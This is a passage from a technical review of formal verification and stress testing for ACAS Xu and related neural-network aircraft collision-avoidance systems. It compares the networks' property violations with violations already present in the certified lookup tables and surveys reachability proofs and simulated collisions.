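Since they have the certified tables, they could separate the two causes by training new networks of the same size on those tables. If the new networks matched more than 90% of the turns, the old networks' mismatches would mostly come from being out of date. If the new networks still matched only 60 or 70%, compression would be the cause.

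### Can compression errors be removed?

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes rounding each input to the nearest grid value before it reaches the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and no violations can occur between the grid points because the network never receives those inputs. The researchers demonstrated this on HorizontalCAS because they didn't have the full grid for the original networks. But rounding also removes the smooth interpolation that Julian and colleagues believe made their networks better than the table in some encounters.

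Rounding doesn't fix errors at the grid points themselves. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains how a *safety net* handles these by keeping part of the table. A verifier tries to confirm, box by box across the input space, that the network agrees with the table. Wherever it can't, the system stores the table's entries for that box. In flight, the system checks the stored entries first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there.

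Estimates differ on how much space the stored entries take up. Boniol and colleagues cite about 65 MB for the networks and safety net combined when one of the table's inputs is fixed, compared with 0.5 MB for the nine networks that replace one table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* mentions an earlier system for turning advice in which the network took up more space than the stored entries. The space needed must depend heavily on how accurate the network is, because every error adds an entry.

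With a complete safety net, the system would give the same advisory as the table in every state. The violation of property 8 would therefore disappear if the table used to build the net satisfies that property, but any violation in the table would remain.

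## Which violations are already present in the lookup table?

Nobody outside the development team can say for certain, because the table that the prototype networks imitate isn't public. The nearest substitute is the set of certified tables, a later version on a different grid. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties on these tables and found that four (1, 2, 5 and 7) fail on at least one table. But most of these failures have little connection to the networks' failures. The networks' failures of properties 7 and 8 are probably compression errors, so only their failures of property 2 might be inherited from the original table, and then probably only in the networks where the previous advisory was a strong turn.

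### Turning a table into a diagram

Each of the five certified tables has nearly 90 million states. Boniol and colleagues converted each table into a binary decision diagram, which is a graph of yes-or-no questions. They also tested Property 11 on these diagrams.

They number the grid values of each input in binary. Tau and the two speeds need four bits each, and the range and the two angles need six each, so a state becomes a string of 30 bits, and each question is about one bit. A full tree of these questions would be larger than the table. But large areas of the table have the same advisory, so many branches of the tree are identical, and the diagram stores each distinct branch only once.

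Numbering the grid values in Gray code, where neighbouring values differ in a single bit, helps keep the diagram small. (In ordinary binary, going from 3 to 4 changes all three bits, from 011 to 100.) The order of the questions also matters. For the strong-right table, reordering them cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The compiled diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for a table. They give the same advisory as the table in every state but leave out the scores.

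### Testing a property on the diagram

To see how the test works, suppose a toy table has three inputs with two values each: the intruder is near or far, it is ahead or behind, and tau is short or long. The table advises a turn if the intruder is near and ahead and tau is short. In the other seven states it advises COC.

The property is "if the intruder is near and ahead, the advisory is a turn". Pairing each of the eight states with each of the two advisories gives 16 pairs, from which we form three sets:

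- the pairs that occur in the table (8 pairs)
- the pairs whose state is in the property's region (4 pairs)
- the pairs whose advisory the property forbids (8 pairs, all those with COC)

The counterexample is the only pair that belongs to all three sets, which combines the state "near, ahead, long tau" with the advisory COC. The property would hold if the three sets had no pair in common.

If the property applies only when tau is short, the second set shrinks to two pairs, the intersection is empty, and the property holds. The verdict would be the same if the region contained no states, because the intersection would also be empty.

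Boniol and colleagues do this with diagrams instead of lists, so they don't have to check the states one by one. Their method uses only true-or-false logic, so it has no rounding error. Thirty bits allow about 1.07 billion patterns, twelve times the number of states, so a carelessly written test could return a pattern that matches no state. But they looked up the counterexamples in the original tables and report that all were genuine.

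### The verdicts

| Property | COC table | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right | Previous advisories originally in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails | all five |
| 2 | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails | the four turns |
| 3 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | all five |
| 4 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | all five |
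| 5 | holds | holds | fails | holds | fails | COC |
| 6 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | COC |
| 7 | holds | fails | fails | holds | holds | COC |
| 8 | – | holds | – | – | – | weak left |
| 9 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | weak right |
| 10 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | strong left |

There are ten failures, five of which are outside the original scope. Those five are all four failures of properties 5 and 7, and the one failure of property 2 on the COC table. The other five are three failures of property 1 and two of property 2.

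This weakens Boniol and colleagues' conclusion that the tables violate several properties previously shown to hold on the networks. Of the four properties that fail on the tables, properties 2 and 7 also fail on the networks, and property 5 fails only on tables whose corresponding networks nobody had tested. Only property 1 was shown to hold on networks and then found to fail on the corresponding tables, and it is one of the two properties that the diagrams can't express.

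Property 5 requires a strong right. It fails in the table used after a strong right but holds in the one used after a strong left, where a strong right would be a reversal. This is odd because repeating a strong right should carry little penalty, so the strong-right table should be one of the easiest in which to satisfy the property.

Somebody may have swapped left and right when labelling the tables. Julian and colleagues count left turns as positive, which is easy to get backwards. The tau of 0 may also matter, because every state in this region is then already a near mid-air collision. The collision penalty is therefore the same for every advisory, and smaller penalties determine which one is chosen. Publishing the counterexamples would probably settle the question.

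### What did the tests of properties 1 and 2 check?

Both properties concern scores, which the diagrams leave out, so Boniol and colleagues must have tested some other condition. The natural replacement is "COC must win". If COC comes last, some turn must win, so this condition would flag every violation of property 2. It would also flag states that satisfy the property, such as those where weak left wins and COC is a close second. If they used this condition, a table that passes satisfies property 2 at its grid points, but one that fails might satisfy it too.

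Li and colleagues mistakenly published the opposite condition, "COC must not win", but that mistake seems unlikely here. The two weak-turn tables would satisfy it only if they advised a turn for every slow intruder nine miles away, including those behind the ownship and falling further back.

Still, the results under "COC must win" aren't what we would expect either. The bias towards repeating the previous advisory should make the COC table the least likely of the five to advise a turn, but it fails the property while both weak-turn tables pass.

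The original tables contain scores, so Boniol and colleagues may have compared them when they looked up their counterexamples. If they did, property 2 fails in the tables after a strong turn. If they looked only at the winning advisory, they confirmed only that the table advises a turn somewhere in the region. The limit of 1,500 in property 1 may also not suit the certified tables, because Katz and colleagues chose it for the prototype's scores and the certified tables may use a different scale.

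Anyone with the tables could resolve this without a diagram by going through the states and comparing the scores. Boniol and colleagues measured an average lookup time of 123 microseconds on a desktop computer. At that speed, looking up all the states in one table would take about three hours, though they call direct verification of the tables computationally prohibitive.

### How many states did each test cover?

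A property about a small region can hold on a table because the region contains hardly any grid points. Boniol and colleagues don't count these points, but we can make a rough estimate for the angles. Bearing and relative heading each take 39 values, which gives 39 × 39 = 1,521 combinations. If the values are evenly spaced from −π to π, they are 0.165 radians (9.5 degrees) apart.

| Property | Combinations of angles in the region, out of 1,521 | Range in feet |
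|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1,521 | at least 55,948 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| 5 | 1 | 250 to 400 |
| 6 | 30 | at least 12,000 |
| 7 | 1,521 | up to 60,760 |
| 8 | 5 | up to 60,760 |
| 9 | 2 | 2,000 to 7,000 |
| 10 | 15 | at least 36,000 |

Properties 3 and 4 are the most doubtful. Each allows a single combination of angles and a 300-foot window of range. The 41 range values cover about 60,000 feet, so the average gap between them is around 1,500 feet. The grid is probably finer at short range, but the window may still contain only one value, or none. If it contains none, properties 3 and 4 hold on all five tables only because no states were tested. Property 5 has an even narrower window, but it must contain at least one grid point because the property fails on two tables.

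The verdicts on properties 7 and 8 are based on many more states. For a single tau, property 7's region contains nearly all of the 9 million states, and property 8's probably contains several thousand.

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, exactly 60 of the 860,672 states on a substitute grid are in the region for property 9. These states combine two bearings, one relative heading, five ranges, two ownship speeds and three intruder speeds. Checking them takes two milliseconds.

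That paper also defines the test more carefully, to include every grid point that an input in the property's region rounds to, even if that point is outside the region. On the substitute grid, for example, a bearing of −0.4 is inside the region of property 9 but rounds to −0.47, which is outside. By this definition, the experiment left out at least 30 states.

The same gap affects the certified tables if Boniol and colleagues tested only the grid points inside each region. A "fails" verdict is still reliable, because one bad state is enough to violate the property, but a "holds" verdict applies to the grid points in the region and perhaps not to every encounter there.

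It is also unclear which values of tau they used. Boniol and colleagues don't say whether they kept to the original ones (0 for property 5 and 100 for property 7), but their verdicts rule out testing both properties at every tau:

1. Property 5 fails on the weak-right and strong-right tables, so its region contains at least one state.
2. The COC table satisfies property 5, so it advises a strong right in that state.
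3. The same state is in the region of property 7, which forbids strong turns.
4. The COC table also satisfies property 7.

If both conditions were encoded as written, steps 2 and 4 contradict each other unless the two tests used different values of tau, presumably the original ones.

The six failures of N(1,7) to N(1,9), the networks exempted from properties 3 and 4, look like correct behaviour unless the lookup table gives different advice. If Boniol and colleagues tested the COC table at those networks' values of tau, and the region wasn't empty, then the table advises a turn where the networks advise COC, and the six failures might be compression errors. If the tests left out the exempted cases, they don't show whether these failures are compression errors.

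### Comparing the networks with the tables

The next table sets the 2026 verdicts on the originally assigned networks against the verdicts on the certified tables for the same previous advisories.

| Property | Networks | Certified tables | What the pair suggests | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold on all 45 | three of five fail | nothing, as the tests differ | – |
| 2, after a weak turn | 17 of 18 fail | both hold | compression errors | moderately, if the test was "COC must win" |
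| 2, after a strong turn | 17 of 18 fail | both fail | possibly inherited | weakly |
| 3 and 4 | hold on all 42 | all hold | the table and networks agree | weakly, as the region may be empty |
| 5 | holds on N(1,1) | holds | they agree | moderately, on very few states |
| 6 and 10 | hold | hold | they agree | fairly firmly |
| 7 | fails on N(1,9) | holds | compression error | fairly firmly |
| 8 | fails on N(2,9) | holds | compression error | firmly |
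| 9 | holds on N(3,3) | holds | they agree | moderately, on few states |

All of these readings assume that the prototype table satisfies and violates the same properties as the certified one. The evidence for property 8 is the strongest because it also includes the designers' comparison with the prototype table.

The violation of property 7 could still come from the prototype table if that table contained a strong turn at a tau of 100. This is possible, since the certified tables for a previous weak turn contain strong turns at that tau, assuming Boniol and colleagues used it to test property 7.

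Property 2 is less clear. If the replacement condition was "COC must win", the tables show no true violation after a weak turn, and half of the 34 network failures look like compression errors, though they could also reflect a change in the table between versions. For the other half, the tables advise a turn in at least some states in the region. The networks may therefore have inherited these violations, but COC could still be second best in every one of those states.

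This comparison lacks a case where a network clearly satisfies a property that its table violates. The table violations of properties 5 and 7 could provide one. A modern verifier could quickly check property 5 on N(3,1) and N(5,1), and property 7 on N(2,9) and N(3,9). If any of these networks passed, it would be a poor copy of the table (or at least of the certified one) but would do better than the table on that property.

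### How can an optimised table behave oddly?

Dynamic programming finds the optimal policy for a given set of costs, grid and model of how aircraft move. Any of the three can produce advice that looks wrong. Most of the evidence comes from the tables for manned aircraft, which advise climbs and descents, so it shows what kinds of quirks such tables contain but not which ones are in the ACAS Xu table.

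In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) rebuilt an early version of the table from its published description. They found that it gives no advisory in an area just before a potential collision, which they described as an artefact of the costs used to compute it. When two aircraft were in level flight, less than 100 feet apart in height and within about 12 seconds of meeting, the encounter was certain to reach a moment when the table stayed at COC despite a chance of a near mid-air collision above 10%.

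The aircraft rarely reach such a moment. When they started 40 seconds before the potential collision, the probability of ever reaching one was at most 0.3%. A property that forbade COC in this area would fail, but the failure would be weak evidence of how often the system lets aircraft collide.

The same researchers found that increasing the grid's resolution while keeping the costs the same raised the probability of a near mid-air collision, although they had expected a finer grid to make the table safer. The optimiser had used the extra detail to reduce alerts, which lowered the total cost but left less margin. The same costs had produced a different balance between alerts and safety on the coarse grid.

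A table with about twice as many grid values for height and climb rates, and new costs chosen to suit that grid, had a 14% lower probability of a near mid-air collision than the original table, with almost exactly the same number of alerts. So a table's behaviour depends on the costs and the grid together, and changing one without the other can introduce new quirks.

**Interpolation.** The tables for manned aircraft blend the scores of the surrounding grid points. This can produce an advisory that none of those points would give. Suppose there are three advisories and two neighbouring grid points:

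| | First point | Halfway | Second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Descend | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| COC | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so it chooses a climb at the first point and a descent at the second, but COC halfway between them. Testing only the grid points would miss this.

ACAS Xu avoids the problem by using the nearest grid point, which makes the edges of its alerting regions jagged. In one simulated encounter plotted by Julian and colleagues, the table and their single large network both advise a left turn, but the network does so slightly earlier. The aircraft following the table changes direction too late to pass behind the intruder and has a near mid-air collision, while the one following the network passes safely in front. Julian and colleagues suggest that the network's smoother boundary may explain the difference.

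The optimiser also relies on assumptions about timing, pilots and intruders, which may be wrong. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) give the clearest example in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They worked with the developers on a version of the table called run 13.

### Fifteen billion counterexamples

Jeannin and colleagues first worked out the *safe regions* for each advisory, meaning the intruder positions with no risk of a near mid-air collision. In such a collision, the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They assumed that both aircraft fly straight and that the pilot obeys the advisory. They proved the regions correct with a theorem prover, then compared the table's advisory with the safe ones at all 648,591,384,375 grid points.

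A grid point counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory was not provably safe but another advisory was. With a pilot who takes three seconds to respond, there were about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the grid. With an immediate response, there were 15.6 billion, or 2.4%. The remaining points are not all safe, because they include states where no advisory could be proved safe.

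In one counterexample, the intruder is 1,200 feet above the ownship and 4,000 feet away horizontally. The horizontal distance is shrinking by 180 feet per second, so it will reach zero in about 22 seconds. The ownship is climbing at 50 feet per second, and the intruder is descending at the same rate.

- With no advisory, the ownship climbs 1,111 feet and the intruder descends 1,111 feet. They swap altitudes and pass about 1,020 feet apart.
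- The table advises "do not climb". The ownship levels off after gaining about 155 feet, while the intruder still descends 1,111 feet. They meet only 67 feet apart in height.

So the advisory turns a safe crossing into a near mid-air collision. The developers traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and began to improve them. Because the fault, found by formal methods, is in the table itself, a network that copied the table perfectly would have the same fault.

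However, many of the 15 billion are probably false alarms. The analysis assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, but in many of these cases ACAS X would have issued another one in time. The analysis is also deliberately pessimistic about COC, since it allows the pilot to accelerate sharply towards the intruder before the next advisory.

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the safe regions to include subsequent advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) allowed the intruder to manoeuvre too, by treating the encounter as a game between two players who decide independently.

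### Searching for collisions

Stress testing starts by finding near mid-air collisions in simulation, then looks for their causes. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used a search algorithm to control the random parts of each encounter, such as the pilots' manoeuvres. The algorithm searches for the most probable sequence of events that leads to a near mid-air collision.

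With the same run 13, the search found collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. The search was designed to cause collisions, so these rates don't measure how often they would happen in normal flight. Many of the scenarios were extremely unlikely.

The table wasn't always the cause. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the pilot's response took their aircraft towards the intruder. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two, and all three ended up following the same vertical instruction. This is a coordination fault, which checking the table alone would not find.

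Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters where a later version of ACAS X fails but the older system, TCAS, does not. They found 28 in 27,000 simulated paths. When they searched for encounters where only TCAS fails, they found 39. Some of the 28 came from the trade-off that von Essen and Giannakopoulou examined. ACAS X alerts later to avoid unnecessary alerts, and this occasionally leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

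Lee and colleagues cite results from the US Federal Aviation Administration showing that ACAS X had 17 to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS, the system it replaces, in ordinary simulations of large sets of encounters. The ACAS X tables can evidently contain many questionable states and still perform better overall than TCAS.

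## Can networks with counterexamples still keep aircraft apart?

A bad advisory lasts one second unless the next decision repeats it. Suppose the ownship flies at 186 feet per second towards an intruder that is 10,000 feet ahead and approaching at 142 feet per second. They would meet in about 30 seconds. The ownship needs 10 or 11 seconds of strong turning to miss the intruder by 500 feet, so it can fly straight for another 20 seconds before it has to turn. If the network wrongly advises a strong left and then switches to the correct strong right, the ownship loses two of those 20 seconds, one turning the wrong way and one turning back.

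The same mistake at a range of 3,400 feet would leave too little time. The kind of error matters as well as its timing. A turn where the table advises COC is usually a nuisance, while COC where the table advises a turn uses up the safety margin. The worst errors persist as the aircraft close in. A network can have thousands of harmless counterexamples, or only a few that recur every second until the collision, and we have to follow the aircraft over time to tell these cases apart.

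### Counterexamples in networks for small drones

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues looked for counterexamples in 50 networks and then checked whether those networks could let aircraft collide. The networks imitate an early table for ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and ten values of tau. Together they take up 792 kB and give the table's advisory in 94.4% of its 121 million states.

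The first test was for *local robustness*. Where neighbouring grid points in the table all have the same advisory, the network should give that advisory everywhere between them. The test works like this:

1. Group neighbouring grid points that have the same advisory.
2. Divide each group into boxes that contain no grid point with a different advisory.
3. Use Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to search each box for an input where another advisory scores as well as the expected one or better.
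4. If there is one, split the box into four and check each piece. Stop splitting when the pieces measure about 5% of each input's full range.
5. Add up the volume of the pieces that passed. Their share of the original box is its robust share.

Irfan and colleagues sampled 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, from 45 of the networks. They left out the five for the largest tau, where the table always advises COC. Every network sampled had some counterexamples, but the median robust share was 99.66% and the mean was 97.68%. Forty-one networks were above 95%, three more were above 80%, and one was at 67.03%.

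These counterexamples are compression errors. The table uses the nearest grid point, and every grid point in each box has the expected advisory, so the table would have given it at the counterexamples too.

The percentages are harder to interpret. A single counterexample makes one of the smallest pieces count entirely as a failure, so the networks look less robust than they are. But the boxes leave out the gaps between regions with different advisories, where we expect most of the errors.

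The robust share also doesn't measure how dangerous each failure is. Irfan and colleagues plot one large box, for a tau of 40 seconds and a previous advisory of strong left, in which the table advises COC throughout. In a few small pockets of that box, the network advises a turn instead, which is probably an error on the cautious side. They don't identify the network that scored 67.03% or say where its failures are. If those failures are all far from the intruder, that network could be safer than one that scores 99.9% and fails just before a collision.

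### Following every possible encounter

The second test used *forward reachability*, which Julian and Kochenderfer had developed for two simpler systems. This method tracks all the positions the aircraft could be in, second by second, rather than simulating one encounter at a time.

Irfan and colleagues fixed the ownship's speed at 186 feet per second and the intruder's at 142. The intruder flies straight, and the ownship turns at exactly the rate for each advisory. The three remaining quantities to track are the intruder's position ahead of or behind the ownship, its position to the left or right, and its heading relative to the ownship's.

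1. Divide all combinations of these three quantities into small cells.
2. For each cell and each network, use the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in the cell.
3. Start with a tau of 100 seconds and mark every cell as reachable.
4. Take each reachable cell and each advisory possible there, and calculate where the intruder could be one second later. Mark every cell that this area touches.
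5. Also mark the cells at the edge of the sensing range, because a new intruder could appear there at any time.
6. Reduce tau by one second and repeat from step 4.
7. Once tau is 0, continue until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If it ever includes a near mid-air collision, the proof has failed.

Step 3 allows the intruder to start directly above or below the ownship, which is harmless while the two aircraft are still 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. As tau falls, the advisories move the ownship away from intruders that would end up too close, leaving an empty area around it.

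The result was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells, but a run with 34.6 million proved that no near mid-air collision was reachable. When the aircraft lost vertical separation, they were at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally, twice the minimum.

So networks with known counterexamples can keep aircraft apart in every encounter in the model. However, the reachability proof covers only one pair of speeds, while the robustness test included all 72 pairs in the table (six ownship speeds and twelve intruder speeds). Most of the counterexamples are probably at other speeds, and for those we don't know whether the ownship would recover in time.

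### What does a guaranteed separation mean?

The coarse grid failed because the method *over-approximates*: it counts some positions as reachable when they aren't. If any part of a cell is reachable, the method treats the whole cell as reachable. If a network could give two advisories in different parts of a cell, the method assumes it could give either one anywhere in the cell.

For example, suppose an intruder starts between 900 and 1,000 feet away and gets 10 feet closer every second for five seconds. It can't end up closer than 850 feet. Now divide the distance into cells 100 feet wide:

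1. After one second, the intruder is between 890 and 990 feet away. This touches the cell from 800 to 900 feet, so the method marks that whole cell as reachable.
2. The method must now allow for an intruder at 800 feet. A second later it could be at 790, so the cell from 700 to 800 feet becomes reachable too.
3. The method adds another cell every second. After five seconds, it can guarantee a separation of only 400 feet.

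The method would report a possible near mid-air collision, although the aircraft never come within 850 feet of each other. With 50-foot cells, the guaranteed separation rises to 650 feet, and with 10-foot cells it reaches the true minimum of 850 feet.

A successful proof is therefore reliable, as long as the assumptions about the aircraft hold. A failed proof might mean that the system is dangerous or only that the cells are too big.

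### Are the networks safer than the table?

Irfan and colleagues ran the same analysis on the table and found a guaranteed separation of 781 feet, compared with 1,000 for the networks. They then allowed for errors in the turn rate. With an error of 0.1 degrees per second, for example, the ownship may turn up to 0.1 degrees per second faster or slower than the model's rate for the advisory. The intruder may also turn at up to that rate, so its heading could change by 10 degrees over 100 seconds.

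They also tried a different starting point, in which the aircraft are already at the same altitude and the intruder appears at the edge of the sensing range. The guaranteed separations, in feet, were:

| Turn-rate error (degrees per second) | Networks, from tau = 100 | Table, from tau = 100 | Networks, from the same altitude | Table, from the same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,600.5 | 2,756.1 |
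| 0.1 | 818.9 | 410 | 2,545.3 | 1,788.9 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 279.5 | 2,438.2 | 1,777.8 |
| 0.3 | – | – | 992.5 | 540.8 |
| 0.4 | – | – | 922.0 | 485.4 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820.1 | 459.6 |

The networks have the higher figure in every row except the first, where the table does better from the same altitude. Each figure is a lower limit, so this doesn't show that the networks are safer. For example, the table's guaranteed minimum is 781 feet, but its true minimum could be 1,200 feet while the networks' is 1,050. The over-approximation may also be worse for the table. Its advisory regions have jagged edges, so more cells may contain two or more advisories, and the method has to allow for all of them.

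To show that the table is worse, we would need an actual flight path in which an aircraft following the table comes within 900 feet of an intruder under the same assumptions. The table's true minimum would then be lower than the networks'. Irfan and colleagues don't report such a path. They conclude, more cautiously, that the results suggest the networks do not make the system less safe, and that the networks pass wherever the table does. Julian and colleagues likewise found that their compressed ACAS Xu networks performed as well as the original table in simulation.

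*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the method checks the aircraft's positions only at separate instants, so in principle a collision could happen between two checks. This gap between checks can't affect the top row of the same-altitude results. The aircraft close at 328 feet per second at most, so if they are 2,600 feet apart at every check, they can't come within 500 feet in between. It could matter when the separation is close to 500 feet, such as the table's 540.8 feet.

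### Reasonable advisories can still add up to a collision

Errors in how an aircraft follows advisories can bring it too close to another aircraft even when the advisories are good. Julian and Kochenderfer proved a separation of 1,046 feet for HorizontalCAS, the simplified system with fixed speeds, but a slight increase in the turn-rate error made a near mid-air collision reachable. They fixed this by lowering the penalty for alerts, recomputing the table and training new networks on it. The new networks passed verification with an error of 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often. The improvement came from changing the table's policy, and networks that copied the old table more accurately might not have helped.

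Pilot delay can also lead to collisions. VerticalCAS, the companion system for climbs and descents, passed when the pilot responded immediately but failed with a three-second delay. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the network advises a descent. The pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb, so the ownship rises past the intruder. The network then advises a climb just as the pilot starts to descend. Each advisory suits the aircraft's positions when it is issued, but together they keep the aircraft close. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal, the collisions were no longer reachable.

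Position errors of up to 5% created a similar problem for HorizontalCAS. In many cells the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right, whatever the previous advisory, so the method couldn't rule out an endless series of reversals, a problem that testing one advisory at a time would not reveal.

A yes-or-no verdict is also less useful when pilots can make mistakes, because one extremely unlikely series of manoeuvres is enough to make the proof fail. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead calculated an upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision. In their model of VerticalCAS, the ownship accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after an alert. From the worst starting position, with 40 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the probability is below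 6.05%. When both aircraft start in level flight, the limit is 4.73%.

These probabilities are high for a safety system, but they are upper limits for the worst starting positions. The table's estimated probabilities were slightly lower, but this doesn't show that the table is safer, because those estimates were not upper limits.

### Properties where a violation does suggest danger

Reachability analysis checks whole encounters, but a property of a single advisory can also be informative if it follows from how aircraft move. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) designed such properties for an earlier set of VerticalCAS networks. It built on the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had worked out for the ACAS X tables, using the later version of those regions, which allows for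 a change of advisory.

An advisory is *safeable* if the aircraft can follow it for one second and still avoid a near mid-air collision afterwards. For instance, a climb advisory is safeable when the intruder is above the ownship if a strong descent one second later would still keep the ownship clear.

The property requires that the network never give an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists. If an encounter starts in a state with a safeable advisory and the network always chooses one, there will be another safeable choice a second later, and so on until the aircraft have passed. After a violation, there may be no later advisory that can prevent a collision in the worst case.

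To check this with Reluplex, which accepts only linear constraints, Julian and colleagues replaced the curved edges of the safeable regions with straight segments, always enlarging the unsafe side. They also divided the ownship's climb rate into 100 narrow ranges and cut each region into thin slices of time. Of the 42,032 resulting queries, 3,957 (9.4%) returned a counterexample. In 2,605 of those, about two thirds, the unsafeable advisory was COC.

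The straight segments don't seem to cause the counterexamples. In a separate test, there were 1,476 counterexamples whether the segments enlarged or reduced the unsafe region, and however short they were. The 9.4% is a share of queries, though, so it doesn't measure how much of the input space is unsafe.

Julian and colleagues interpret some of the counterexamples as signs of a real problem. In one, the aircraft are close in height and about to meet, but the network advises COC across a large area. They recommend changing both the policy and the network to discourage that advice.

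Many others are on the boundary between two advisories. At some points, a descent is the only safeable choice on one side and a climb is the only one on the other. The network would have to switch between them at exactly the right point, which an approximation can't be expected to do. Julian and colleagues call this requirement too strict. Property 2 is strict too, but here the forbidden advisory might lead to a collision. It is better to act earlier, so that the aircraft never reach a position where only one advisory is safeable. The replacement Julian and colleagues propose, *safeable2*, does roughly this by requiring that at least two advisories remain safeable.

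The property also doesn't account for how the aircraft reached a given state, a point made in the 2021 work on probabilities. If the network's earlier advisories always steer the ownship away from a dangerous state, a bad advisory for that state will never affect a flight.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, later searched VerticalCAS networks more completely, using a tool that handles the curved boundaries exactly. They considered only intruders in level flight and ignored COC advisories. The networks used after a "do not climb" or "do not descend" advisory passed, but the other six they tested failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the ownship has been told to climb and the network reverses this to a descent. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds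 later, although another advisory would have avoided it.

The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact method, because straight-line approximations produced false counterexamples. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they also found counterexamples in the two networks that had passed.

### How much of this applies to the original 45 networks?

The small-drone networks, HorizontalCAS, and VerticalCAS all differ from the 45 ACAS Xu networks, so proofs about them don't apply to those 45. Clavière and colleagues analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves, with a method that covers every instant between decisions. In their model, both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the ownship at 700 feet per second and the intruder in a straight line at 600. The encounter begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet of the ownship.

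They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes. After 12 days of computing, they had proved that the aircraft would not collide from 90.3% of the starting states. The rest are undecided. The proven share fell to about 75% when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right.

This analysis uses N(1,1) to N(5,1), all of which except N(1,1) violate property 2. But property 2 covers only distant intruders and ownships flying much faster than them, so none of its counterexamples can occur in this scenario. The result shows that networks with counterexamples can work well in other situations, but it doesn't test whether they recover from those errors.

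The speeds also make a large difference. Bak and Tran tested a version of the original networks that rounds positions to 250 feet and headings to 1.5 degrees before choosing an advisory. With the ownship at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, they proved this version safe in about a minute. When they allowed the full range of speeds, they found collisions with the original, unrounded networks.

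The ownship is faster than the intruder in all of these fixed-speed proofs for turning advice. Julian and Kochenderfer could not verify HorizontalCAS at equal speeds, and they note that their method can't guarantee safety against an intruder that can manoeuvre at least as well as the ownship. This is a serious limitation for small drones. The ACAS sXu prototype covers drones flying at up to 472 feet per second and intruders at up to 1,200, so the proof for a drone at 186 and an intruder at 142 leaves out the encounters in which a drone is least able to get out of the way.

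## Have the networks been shown to cause collisions in simulated flight?

Bak and Tran found simulated encounters in which an aircraft following the original 45 networks has a near mid-air collision, usually because the ownship is slow and the intruder is fast. The simulated conditions were favourable to the networks. Sensors were perfect, turns started instantly at exactly the advised rate, both speeds stayed constant and the intruder flew straight, so sensor noise and slow pilot responses can't explain the failures. However, the simulation used the networks' raw scores, without the penalties the full system adds in flight.

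### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran search backward from collisions, because a forward search would have to begin with every possible encounter, and almost all of them end safely. To keep the number of cases manageable, they *quantise* the system, rounding positions, headings and speeds before passing them to a network. With steps of 500 feet, for example, every distance between 1,000 and 1,500 feet along one axis becomes 1,250.

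1. Take one group of collision states. The ownship is in a particular 500-foot square near the intruder, its heading and both speeds lie in narrow ranges, and its last advisory was, say, weak right.
2. Run both aircraft backwards for one second, with the ownship undoing a weak right turn. This gives the exact set of states they could have come from.
3. For each rounded state in that set, run the five networks that could have been active, one for each previous advisory. Keep only the states where a network really does advise weak right.
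4. Repeat from step 2 with whatever is left. If nothing is left, no encounter can end in this group of collisions. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the networks' range, the search has found a complete path from a legitimate start to a collision.

The coarsest version has 1,267,200 groups of collision states to check.

A path found this way shows only that the rounded system can fail. Bak and Tran therefore pick a starting point from the middle of the set they found and simulate the encounter forwards, giving the original networks exact inputs. If the aircraft still collide, the collision is genuine within the model. If not, Bak and Tran halve the rounding steps in turn and search again. With the full range of speeds, they usually found a genuine collision in less than a minute.

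### Four collisions

The paper gives second-by-second data for four encounters. The final column below gives the result of flying both aircraft straight from each starting state, as if the ownship had no avoidance system.

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final distance with the networks (ft) | Distance if the ownship flies straight (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
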